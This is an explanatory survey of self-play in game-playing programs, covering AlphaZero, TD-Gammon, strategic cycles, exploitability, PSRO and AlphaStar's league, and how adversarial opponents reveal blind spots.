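# Which environments let self-play surpass humans without leaving hidden blind spots

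## How self-play works, and how a blind spot is defined and measured

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies or earlier versions of itself. It needs no records of human games, only the rules and a lot of computing. Programs trained largely or wholly in this way have overtaken the best human players at backgammon, chess, Go, poker and Stratego. Yet in Go, weak opponents built to find faults have beaten programs far stronger than any human. A superhuman program can evidently still have a blind spot, meaning a kind of situation, reachable in legal play, where it errs badly and which ordinary matches do not reveal.

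### Games, policies and search

Most of the games discussed here are two-player and zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A chess win counts +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and a draw counts 0 for both. Chess and Go also have perfect information, since both players see the whole board. Poker has hidden information, because each player holds cards the other cannot see.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in every situation the player can tell apart. A good chess policy can put all the probability on one move, but a poker player has to randomize, because predictable play would soon give away their cards. A value estimate predicts the result from a given position, for instance as a number between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win). Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. Unlimited search would make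 value estimates unnecessary, but games like Go are too large for that. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of decision points in Go at roughly 10^170. Every practical program therefore searches a tiny part of the tree of possible moves and relies on a value estimate wherever it stops.

### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, is the standard example of self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one procedure to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), given only the rules of each game. A single neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the position's value. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then proceeds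 in a loop.

1. **Search.** From the current position the program runs 800 simulations. Each one walks down the tree of possible moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined; the network evaluates that position once, and the program updates the averages along the path.
2. **Move.** The program converts the number of visits each move received into a set of probabilities, π, and draws its move from them. The same network plays both sides.
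3. **Result.** When the game ends, the rules give the outcome z: −1, 0 or +1.
4. **Training.** The program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the value estimate toward the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.
5. **Repetition.** The updated network plays the next games.

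Within a simulation, the program chooses moves using a formula that *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives for AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played only Go. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions searched so far after that move. U is a bonus equal to a constant × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + visits to this move), where P is the probability the network gave the move. The bonus is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search visits the move more often.

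The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training teaches the network to prefer those moves, so the next search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. It then played 100-game matches against two champion programs, losing no games to Stockfish at chess and eight to Elmo at shogi.

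Without some randomness, two copies of one network would play nearly the same game repeatedly. In *Alphazero news*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, AlphaZero co-author Matthew Lai (posting as matthewlai) named two sources of variety. The first is noise at the root of the search. AlphaGo Zero replaces the network's probabilities p for the current position with 0.75p + 0.25η, where η is a random set of proportions that sum to 1. Any legal move may then be tried, though the search can still reject it. The second is choosing each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits in the search. In a real match, the program would take the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero sampled moves this way for the first 30 moves of each training game and then switched to the most visited move.

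Both kinds of variety start from the probabilities the network already gives to moves. If a line of play needs ten moves in a row, and the search gives each a one per cent chance, the line will come up about once in 10^20 games. AlphaZero played about 10^7 games of Go. This limits coverage, which is the share of reachable situations that come up often enough in training games for the network to learn from them.

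### Why beating every earlier version is not enough

AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and adopted the new network only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continuously. In training, both programs played only against versions of themselves.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the assumption behind self-play that a version which beats the one before it also beats all earlier versions. This holds in a transitive game, where A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. It fails in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that always plays rock switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again, so each version beats the one before it without the learner improving overall.

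Even a player that beats all its predecessors can have a blind spot. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that has played only rock and then switches to paper beats every earlier version of itself, but it would lose every game to scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that players who seem to form a simple ranking may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed, and that no finite set of players can rule this out without further assumptions about the game.

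### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

The measure therefore has to include opponents nobody has met. Let u(x, y) be the average payoff to a player with policy x against an opponent with policy y. The best response to x is the policy y that minimizes u(x, y), which is the opponent's highest-scoring reply to that one fixed player.

A pair of policies (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing only their own policy:

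u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) for every alternative x′ and y′.

In two-player zero-sum games every equilibrium yields the same payoff, the game value V. A player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least V on average, whoever sits opposite. Exploitability is the shortfall from that assurance in the worst case:

exploitability of x = V − (minimum over y of u(x, y)).

It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for any other. Where the two seats differ, as in poker, researchers average the shortfall over both. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) gives the formula for a pair (x, y):

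½ × [(maximum over x′ of u(x′, y)) − (minimum over y′ of u(x, y′))].

The game value cancels out of this version, so researchers can measure how far a player is from optimal play without solving the game.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, and V is 0. Consider a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock (½), ties with paper (¼) and loses to scissors (¼), for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Always playing rock would break even against this player, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 per game. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. The same player breaks even on average against an equilibrium opponent, so even a long match against perfect play would not reveal the weakness.

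According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, but with hidden information it can oscillate and end in policies that are easy to exploit. The convergence result describes where the process ends up, so it does not establish what a network of limited size has learned after 21 million games.

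### Average strength and worst-case strength

Rating lists and matches against champions measure a player's average performance against the opponents it happens to meet. The usual scale is Elo, which gives each player a single number. The chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)), so a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. In tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero's network alone, choosing moves without search, was rated 3,055.

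*Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that a single rating per player cannot represent a strategic cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This limitation seems fairly minor among ordinary players. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo frequently predicted the results of real games better than more complex models designed to capture effects such as cycles, although those models did better when players had met often. But accurate predictions for games among existing players don't show how one of them would do against a new opponent trained to beat it.

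The difference between the two kinds of strength can be large. Timbers and colleagues used a common learning method to train an agent at Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. The agent lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium player produced by a regret-minimisation algorithm. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response would win against a player who moves at random. The match alone therefore revealed less than a third of the agent's weakness.

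Computing an exact best response requires examining every situation in the game. This is barely possible for limit hold'em poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go. Current practice reflects this limit. For example, *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026), which tests a new training method, uses a rating system for perfect-information games and reports exact exploitability for small games such as Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice.

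In chess and Go, the exact exploitability figure would be of little use anyway. A strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how hard the best response is to find. They freeze the player under test, which turns the game into an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and train an opponent against it. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, and the amount of training it needed is a second measure of the frozen player's strength.

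Failing to find an exploit is weaker evidence than finding one. In chess, their method beat a version of AlphaZero trained for 50,000 steps but found no exploit in versions trained for 100,000 or more. They attribute this to a lack of signal, because an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. The later versions may have been sound, or the attacker may never have won often enough to start learning.

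### Three tests of robustness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into three tests. In the paper, an adversary is a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. The longer 2024 version gives the full definitions.

A program is human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. The definition rests on a thought experiment in which an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The improvement must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. For example, Go beginners often rush to capture stones that are already lost, which wastes moves but can happen to block an attack, and they drop the habit as they improve.

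Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games against the victim while using no more compute per move than the victim does. In practice, researchers can only establish an upper limit, because a successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the training compute it used. For a 50 per cent win rate, the minimum is at most the victim's own training compute, since repeating the victim's training would produce an equal opponent. The most informative measure is therefore the adversary's training compute as a fraction of the victim's.

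Inference-compute robustness is how fast the victim's results against an adversary improve when the victim gets more search. In Go, researchers measure search in visits, the number of simulated continuations per move. For comparison, the victim also plays a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. If extra visits help much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim lacks this kind of robustness. A program may be robust in this sense but not in others, since a fault that more search repairs can still take little compute to find and be obvious to an amateur.

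### Misjudged positions and predictable mixtures

Two different faults can make a player exploitable, and the first is misjudging positions. In a zero-sum game of perfect information, every position has one correct value, the result under best play by both sides. A program has a gap wherever its estimate is far from that value, and an opponent can exploit the gap by steering the game there. Timbers and colleagues found an example in a Go version of AlphaZero that they had trained. Their attacker did not pass until the board was almost full. AlphaZero's network, which still predicted a win, then passed and lost on the count. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that the network had seen such boards only at the very start of training and later forgot that they lead to a loss. The example's weakness is that the loss depends on computer scoring, since human players would have removed the dead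 stones and given AlphaZero the win.

In games of hidden information, a player can estimate the value of every move correctly and still be exploitable. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against an opponent who plays this mixture, each move is worth zero. A program that looks one move ahead using these correct values therefore rates constant rock as highly as the equilibrium mixture, even though constant rock loses every game to paper. This happens because a move's value depends on how often the player makes it. The weakness here is a predictable mixture of moves, so there is no bad position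 for a deeper search to find.

Researchers hold five main views about what determines whether self-play leaves blind spots. The first is that chance in the game may provide enough exploration, as when dice rolls in backgammon lead to positions that neither copy of the program would have chosen. The second is that cycles among strategies may matter most, since a program that plays only itself can go round them without getting stronger. The third, which is stricter, is that only training toward an equilibrium gives assurance against blind spots, because only a policy close to equilibrium has a small worst-case loss to opponents it has never met. The fourth is that search during play may make up for the network's errors, provided that it looks far enough past a wrong estimate before the program chooses a move. The fifth is that the learner itself may be the limit, because a network that cannot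 represent the rule that decides the outcome will keep misjudging positions however many games it plays.

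## The view that chance in the game does the exploring: backgammon

In the 1990s, backgammon was the only complex board game in which a program had taught itself to play about as well as the best humans. *The neural net backgammon programs*, a survey page last updated in 2001, describes attempts to repeat this success in chess and Go as discouraging by comparison. The most obvious difference is that backgammon uses dice and the other two games don't.

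In backgammon, two players move 15 checkers each in opposite directions around a track of 24 points, according to dice rolls. The first to take all their checkers off the far end wins. Landing on a lone enemy checker hits it, which sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there, and a run of such points forms a wall called a prime. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken off a single checker wins a gammon, worth double. Players can also raise the stakes with a doubling cube. One player offers to double, and the other either accepts or forfeits the current stake.

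### What the dice contribute

The main advocate of this view is Gerald Tesauro, the IBM researcher who wrote the program TD-Gammon. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) points out that dice expose the learner to more of the game. Each turn has 21 distinct rolls, so ten turns allow more than 10^13 sequences of rolls, and two copies of one network keep meeting new positions even if they always play their top-rated move. Without such variety, self-play can settle into a narrow range of positions and a very poor strategy that works only against itself. Earlier researchers had found such faults in checkers and Go.

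Dice also help end games. A learner that starts with random weights plays at random, and if its games never finished, it would have no result to learn from. In a game without dice, two random strategies might shuffle back and forth indefinitely unless the rules forbade it. In backgammon, checkers move backwards only when hit, and the dice break up repetitions. Games between random players last hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human play, but they always end with a winner.

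The third benefit is that dice make the value of a position change more smoothly, which makes it easier for the network to learn. Under perfect play, a chess position is a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn by one square can change the result. The true value of a backgammon position is an average over future rolls, so a small change in the position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. A network that has learned the value of one position therefore has a fair estimate for similar positions, and it learns more from the same number of training games.

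### Temporal-difference learning

TD-Gammon used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves each prediction toward the one that follows it. A neural network takes in the position and outputs P, an estimate of White's chance of winning. For each roll, the program applies the network to every legal move and plays the one that looks best for the side to move. It then changes the network's weights by

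Δw = α × (P(t+1) − P(t)) × [g(t) + λ·g(t−1) + λ²·g(t−2) + …].

Here P(t) is the estimate for position t, and g(t) is its gradient, or how much that estimate would rise per unit increase in each weight. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black did) replaces the next prediction. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes experiments with α set to 0.1 and λ to 0.7.

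Suppose the network gave White a 0.50 chance of winning in the first position and 0.52 in the second, and now gives 0.60 in the third. A weight whose gradient was 0.2 in the first position and 0.3 in the second changes by 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.52) × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.0035. This raises the estimate for the second position by about 0.001 and the first by slightly less, and thousands of other weights change at the same time. If White's chances improved only because of a lucky roll, the correction is a mistake, but unlucky rolls cause errors in the other direction, and the errors tend to average out over many games. AlphaZero instead trains its value estimate directly on final results.

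### TD-Gammon's results

The first networks received only the number of checkers on each point. Tesauro trained them for 50,000 to 200,000 games of self-play, depending on their size, and the largest took two weeks on an IBM workstation. At the start they won about 1 per cent of games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. By the end the best network won 66 per cent. Another network with the same input coding was trained on more than 15,000 positions with moves chosen by a human expert, and it won 59 per cent. It lost to the self-taught network by 55 to 45 over 10,000 games.

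Tesauro then created TD-Gammon 1.0 by giving the network some hand-written features from one of his earlier programs, such as the strength of a blockade. Version 2.0 had much more training and a shallow search of the opponent's replies. The results of the matches against leading players, in points won or lost, were as follows.

| Version | Human opponents | Games | Net result | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
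| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several, including Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey and Joe Sylvester | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Because of the dice and doubling cube, 40 games are far too few to separate two nearly equal players, so expert analysis of individual moves is better evidence. Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that TD-Gammon 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and expected it to win a long session because it never tires. Woolsey, then ranked among the world's top players, judged its positional sense far better than his own. TD-Gammon also changed how people play opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For 30 years, nearly all experts had exposed a checker on their 5 point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers, and within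 a few years tournament players had almost entirely switched. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that TD-Gammon with shallow search surpassed even the best humans, and that at least two other neural-network programs appeared to do the same.

### How much credit belongs to the game

If backgammon itself makes self-play work, then a much cruder learning method should also succeed there. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this with hill-climbing. They used a network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero, and repeated a simple procedure:

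1. Add random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger.
2. Play the two against each other in pairs of games, with the same dice for both games and the sides swapped, so that luck largely cancels.
3. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way toward the challenger's. Later in training, the challenger has to win five out of six, and then seven out of eight.

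The champion moves only 5 per cent of the way toward a winning challenger because a challenger can win a short match by luck. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players reached about 45 per cent. Only one of ten further runs with the same schedule for tightening the test produced a competitive player. All ten runs worked when the test became stricter only once challengers were succeeding often enough.

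Pollack and Blair also trained players against fixed opponents taken from earlier in the original run. All of these players did worse than a version trained against the current champion. The learner soon had little left to learn from a weak fixed opponent, and a strong one won too often at first for the learner to make progress.

They concluded that TD learning helped but was not the main reason for TD-Gammon's success. They gave more weight to self-play and the dynamics of backgammon, and did not think randomness alone was enough. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead in property tends to grow. In their backgammon games, by contrast, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between 15 and 85 per cent while the two sides could still hit each other, so almost every decision had some effect on the result. They also argued that a learner playing itself has an incentive to narrow the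 game, for instance by always steering toward a draw, so that its weaknesses are never exposed. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep leading to new positions.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, disputed the claim that hill-climbing had roughly matched his 1992 networks. When he tested those networks against Pubeval under the same conditions, the one the same size as the hill-climbing network won 55.7 per cent of games, and one twice as large won 60.2 per cent. He estimated that the gap between 55.7 per cent and the hill-climbing network's 40 to 45 per cent was worth 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

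Tesauro's working hypothesis was that hill-climbing had learned only a linear evaluation, which adds up a fixed score for each feature of the board. Such an evaluation can penalize exposed checkers, but it can't make the value of a point depend on where the other checkers are. Pubeval is also linear, and hill-climbing failed even to equal it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best player won 41 per cent, and its weights had stayed so small that the network could only behave linearly. The hypothesis need not apply to evolutionary methods in general. *GP-Gammon* (2005), which evolved whole programs instead of network weights, reached 58 per cent against Pubeval.

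The reply rebuts only part of the original argument. A crude method did learn decent backgammon from scratch, so the game must be unusually easy to learn, but reaching expert level also took a better algorithm. Neither side tested the effect of the dice separately. Pollack and Blair kept the game and changed the algorithm, whereas a direct test would keep the algorithm and remove the dice.

### Where backgammon programs stay weak

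The early weaknesses were in technical positions, where a human can work out the exact odds but a network only estimates them. Woolsey's examples, reported in *the neural net backgammon programs*, include races and bringing checkers home past an opponent's outpost. Backgammon games regularly end in races, so rarity does not explain the trouble with them. Tesauro's full-game network found the best move in only about 65 per cent of 248 racing positions, substantially fewer than networks trained on races alone. He suspected that the network's design and the way it encoded the board were to blame.

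Other weaknesses do involve unusual positions. In a back game, a player who is far behind holds points deep in the opponent's home area and waits, perhaps for dozens of moves, for a chance to hit a late checker. In 2005, users of an internet backgammon server found that they could do well against a bot running GNU Backgammon by deliberately playing back games. Johansen (2005), in *Re: [Bug-gnubg] GnuBG faring poorly in back games*, reviewed two games that the bot had lost at 16 points each and found that it had repeatedly passed up the chance to build a prime, which would have forced the human to break up their own position before the chance to hit came. He also suspected that the bot was misconfigured or outdated, so the games are weak evidence about the program at full strength. But Joseph Heled (2011), who had worked on GNU Backgammon's networks, also described computer players as poor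 at back games, "GNUBG especially".

The usual way to find such errors is a rollout. For each candidate move, the program plays the game to the end thousands of times with different dice, then compares the average results. If the move it first preferred comes out clearly worse, its estimate was wrong. But the program also chooses the moves inside the rollout. If it plays back games badly, it will misplay both sides thousands of times, and more repetitions won't remove the error. Tesauro noted a consensus that rollouts by intermediate programs were reliable in most "normal" positions without too much contact between the sides. GNU Backgammon's manual adds that stopping a rollout early to save time may introduce systematic error.

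In *Re: current development*, a 2019 thread on the GNU Backgammon mailing list, Timothy Chow described "one glaring hole" in that program and in eXtreme Gammon, then the two leading bots. It consisted of superbackgames (back games with most of a player's checkers far behind), containing enemy checkers with scattered forces, and rolling a prime all the way around the board. One of Chow's examples has five black checkers on each of Black's 6, 4 and 2 points and five white ones on each of the 5, 3 and 1 points. He wrote that the bots' evaluations and rollouts both gave nonsense about doubling there, at any setting. Another participant, Nikos Papachristou, had argued that deeper search makes up for such errors. Chow agreed that changing the default settings helps, but thought the position Papachristou had corrected this way was a lucky case.

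More training can repair some of this. Philippe Michel (2019) reported that adding a few hundred prime-rolling positions to GNU Backgammon's training set made a substantial difference, with no obvious harm elsewhere. The positions were picked partly by hand, so the repair came from outside self-play. Back games may be harder to fix, since Heled spent a very long time trying to train a network for them and failed.

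Programs may have improved since 2019, but routine tests might not show it. The website Backgammon Galaxy tests its current engines on 1,721 doubling decisions drawn at random from its database, using eXtreme Gammon rollouts as the standard. A random sample of ordinary games will contain few superbackgames, and any flaw in eXtreme Gammon's play will affect the answers used to grade the engines.

### Whether an opponent can exploit them

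A misjudged position counts as a blind spot only if play can reach it. Heled doubted that anyone could reliably steer a bot into such positions and profit from them, and he thought very unlikely positions didn't matter for a program that only plays. Chow wanted to judge a program from any legal position, because people use bots to analyse whatever comes up in their games. He also cited players' reports of beating older versions of both programs by steering for these positions in money games with no limit on the doubling cube.

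As Chow described it, the human typically loses a long string of games before reaching a favourable one. The bot then evaluates its losing position as winning, so it keeps raising the stakes with the doubling cube, and one such game can be worth thousands of points. TD-Gammon's estimates, for example, were often off by a tenth of a point or more, but it still chose good moves because similar positions had the same error, which cancelled when it compared them. A doubling decision depends on the estimate itself, so the error doesn't cancel. Chow guessed that newer versions were still vulnerable, though less so, and noted that a cap on the cube might block the method.

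No one appears to have published an experiment on training an adversary against a strong backgammon program. The evidence for exploitable faults therefore comes from a few skilled humans, and nobody knows how much an automated attack would find. Dice might make an attack harder, because a bad roll can spoil a plan at any time.

### Substitutes for dice, and what they leave out

If variety is what matters, other sources of chance ought to work in games without dice. Tesauro suggested starting training games from random positions or having the network sample its moves from a probability distribution. Early self-taught programs for Go and Othello had already needed injected noise, and the best Othello network convincingly beat a conventional program of "intermediate-advanced" strength. Pollack and Blair mention another approach, having the experimenter force the opening moves. AlphaZero later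 surpassed humans at chess and Go with noise in its search and random sampling of its moves. Self-play can therefore produce a very strong player without dice, provided something else varies the games.

None of these methods supplies an opponent that has a plan. Dice change the positions a player faces, but the player still chooses the moves. TD-Gammon always played its top-rated move in training, so it never played a move that it ranked second after every roll. Bad luck can leave a player with several checkers far behind, so ordinary back games do come up. A superbackgame probably requires a player to invite hits turn after turn, which a program that rates those moves as mistakes won't do. Exploration noise is also very unlikely to produce such a long series of moves.

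Tesauro had seen a mild form of this in 1992. His networks trained on human moves copied the expert's blocking style, and often ended up in back games and battles between opposing primes that they could not evaluate. The self-taught network preferred to run and attack. Tesauro saw this as an advantage, since a self-taught player at least learns to handle the situations its own strategy creates. But the same habit is a weakness against an opponent who wants a back game, because the program has had little practice in the positions it avoids.

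## The view that cycles among strategies decide: StarCraft, Dota and fighting games

A second view is that the choice of opponent matters more than dice, which vary the positions a self-taught player meets but still leave it playing a copy of itself. If strategies beat one another in a ring, as in rock-paper-scissors, a learner can keep beating its latest version without improving. Balduzzi and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this problem. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, then argued that the problem fades as players get stronger, at least in the kinds of games people enjoy. If they are right, self-play is safe where differences in skill outweigh the cycles, but needs help elsewhere.

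### Splitting results into a ranking and cycles

Take a group of players, and let φ(v, w) be v's chance of beating w minus one half, so that 0 means an even match. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any such set of results splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + ψ(v, w).

The rating f(v) is v's average result against the whole group, itself included. The cycle part ψ is the part of each result that the ratings don't explain. For each player, ψ sums to zero over the group, so a player who does better than the ratings predict against one opponent must do worse than they predict against at least one other.

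Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of games, B beats C in 70 per cent, and A beats C in only 45 per cent. If each strategy is scored by its average margin over a 50 per cent win rate, with a match against itself counted as 0, A's score in percentage points is (0 + 20 − 5)/3 = +5, B's is 0 and C's is −5.

| Pairing | Win rate | Above 50% | Rating difference | Cycle part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | +20 | +5 | +15 |
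| B against C | 70% | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| A against C | 45% | −5 | +10 | −15 |

Self-play makes no lasting progress in this group. A learner that starts as C moves to B, then to A, and then back to C, because C beats A. If the ratings of A, B and C are spread out to +20, 0 and −20 and the cycle part stays the same, A beats B 85 per cent of the time, B beats C 85 per cent and A beats C 75 per cent. The cycle part no longer changes who usually wins, so a learner that keeps beating its last version moves from C up to A and stays there.

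The split depends on who is in the group. Adding an exact copy of C to the first table lowers A's average to +2.5 and raises B's to +5. B then has the top rating, although nobody has changed how they play.

### How self-play chases its own tail

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game, which is made entirely of cycles, to show what goes wrong in self-play. Each player is a point in a disc, and player v = (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against player w = (w₁, w₂). The centre ties with everyone and is the equilibrium. The further a player is from the centre, the higher a best response scores against it.

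Suppose a learner starts at (1, 0) and improves against a copy of itself in steps of 0.1. Against a copy at (w₁, w₂), its score rises fastest in the direction (w₂, −w₁), which is at right angles to the line from the centre to the copy. The first step takes the learner to (1, −0.1), where it beats the original version by 0.1. The second takes it to (0.99, −0.2), where it beats the previous version by about the same margin. Each step turns the learner nearly 6 degrees around the centre, and each version beats the one before. By the 32nd step, the learner is more than halfway round and loses to the original version. It has also drifted outward, which makes it easier to exploit than it was at the start.

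Self-play also cycles among mixed strategies in rock-paper-scissors. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran 5,000 steps of plain gradient self-play on this game and measured an exploitability of 1.999, where 2 is the worst possible. Yet the average of the learner's strategies over a full cycle is close to the equilibrium. Most remedies use this fact in some way.

### Whether cycles fade with skill

Czarnecki and colleagues picture a game as a spinning top. Its height represents skill, and its width at each height represents the number of strategies at that level that counter one another. There are few ways to play superbly and few ways to lose to everybody, so the top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

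"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that enormous cycles exist. In Go, each player can place stones on their own half of the board as a code for their identity. Once both have read the code, they look up who is supposed to win, and the designated loser resigns. This can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play like this, though, and the proof doesn't establish how much cycling there is among good players.

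For that, they generated a sample of about 1,000 programs for each of eight small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, by varying the search and the random seed. Some programs tried to lose. They then sorted the programs into layers. The first layer contains the programs that an equilibrium over the whole group would use, the second those that an equilibrium over the remainder would use, and so on. A large layer means many styles that counter one another, and the layers were largest at middling strength. The layers kept growing with skill in Kuhn poker and in Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, so those two games did not have the shape.

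*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found the spinning top in human games from two chess servers, where no layer had many more than 50 members. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the largest layers at middle Elo ratings and smaller ones above and below.

This is decent evidence about ordinary players and much weaker evidence about superhuman ones. In tic-tac-toe, the deepest of the sampled programs search the whole game and never lose, so they cannot form cycles. The human records contain no superhuman play. Neither the small-game programs nor the human records include an opponent trained to beat one particular player, which is usually needed to expose a blind spot. Czarnecki and colleagues also found the shape among about 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, including some trained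 specifically to beat others. But they caution that this shape reflects how DeepMind trained AlphaStar, and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

The shape does lead to a useful rule for training. If the learner's opponents include a complete layer, a new player that beats all of them must belong to a higher layer. The population therefore has to be about as large as the top is wide at that height. When Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this with their sampled programs, small populations cycled, while those above a critical size almost always reached the best strategies. A population of 50 was enough for the chess data. They also suggest that search and imitation of humans help by starting the learner nearer the narrow end, which would explain why AlphaZero succeeded by playing only against itself.

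### Fictitious play and PSRO

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, trains each new version against the average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock answers with paper. Against a history of one rock and one paper, its best answer is still paper, which beats rock and ties with itself, whereas naive self-play would switch to scissors. The learner switches to scissors only once the history contains enough paper. Its runs of the same move get longer, and the overall history approaches a third of each move. In two-player zero-sum games, this average converges to an equilibrium, although the newest version may still play only rock. The method also wastes many games on old versions that the learner already beats every time.

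Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose opponents more selectively:

1. Play every pair of agents in the population and put the results in a table.
2. Compute an equilibrium of that table, which assigns each agent a probability.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new agent to the population and start again.

In the first three-player example above, the equilibrium gives A and C probability 4/9 each and B 1/9. If the game had no cycles, all the probability would go to the strongest agent, and PSRO would reduce to self-play.

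Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with fictitious play and two forms of PSRO in Blotto and a similar game. The final self-play agent did worst in both. But when they kept every agent that self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed fictitious play and standard PSRO in Blotto. Some of the other methods' advantage over self-play may therefore come from keeping old versions.

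The theory behind PSRO assumes that step 3 finds a better response whenever one exists. A neural network trained for a limited time may miss one, and PSRO can then stop at a population that looks like an equilibrium but isn't.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units. Three of these units, void rays, stalkers and immortals, counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. DeepMind reported in *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about its StarCraft program, that even fictitious play had failed to produce strong agents.

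Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe what replaced it. They first trained networks to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, then put them into a league with three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one per race, try to beat everyone. They play 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past members of the league. The other 15 per cent go to past exploiters and to old versions they can no longer beat.
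- Three main exploiters play the main agents and look for weaknesses. When one beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or runs out of time, a frozen copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the imitation network.
- Six league exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They need not be robust themselves.

Past opponents get more weight the harder they are for a main agent to beat. An opponent it beats with probability x has weight (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, an opponent it beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one it beats nine times in ten. This matters because a rare but effective counter-strategy would have little effect on a plain average. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

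Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in a simpler setting, with one map and one race. For the choice of opponents, they reported Elo against a fixed set of test agents and the win rate, averaged over training, against whichever past version was hardest for the learner to beat.

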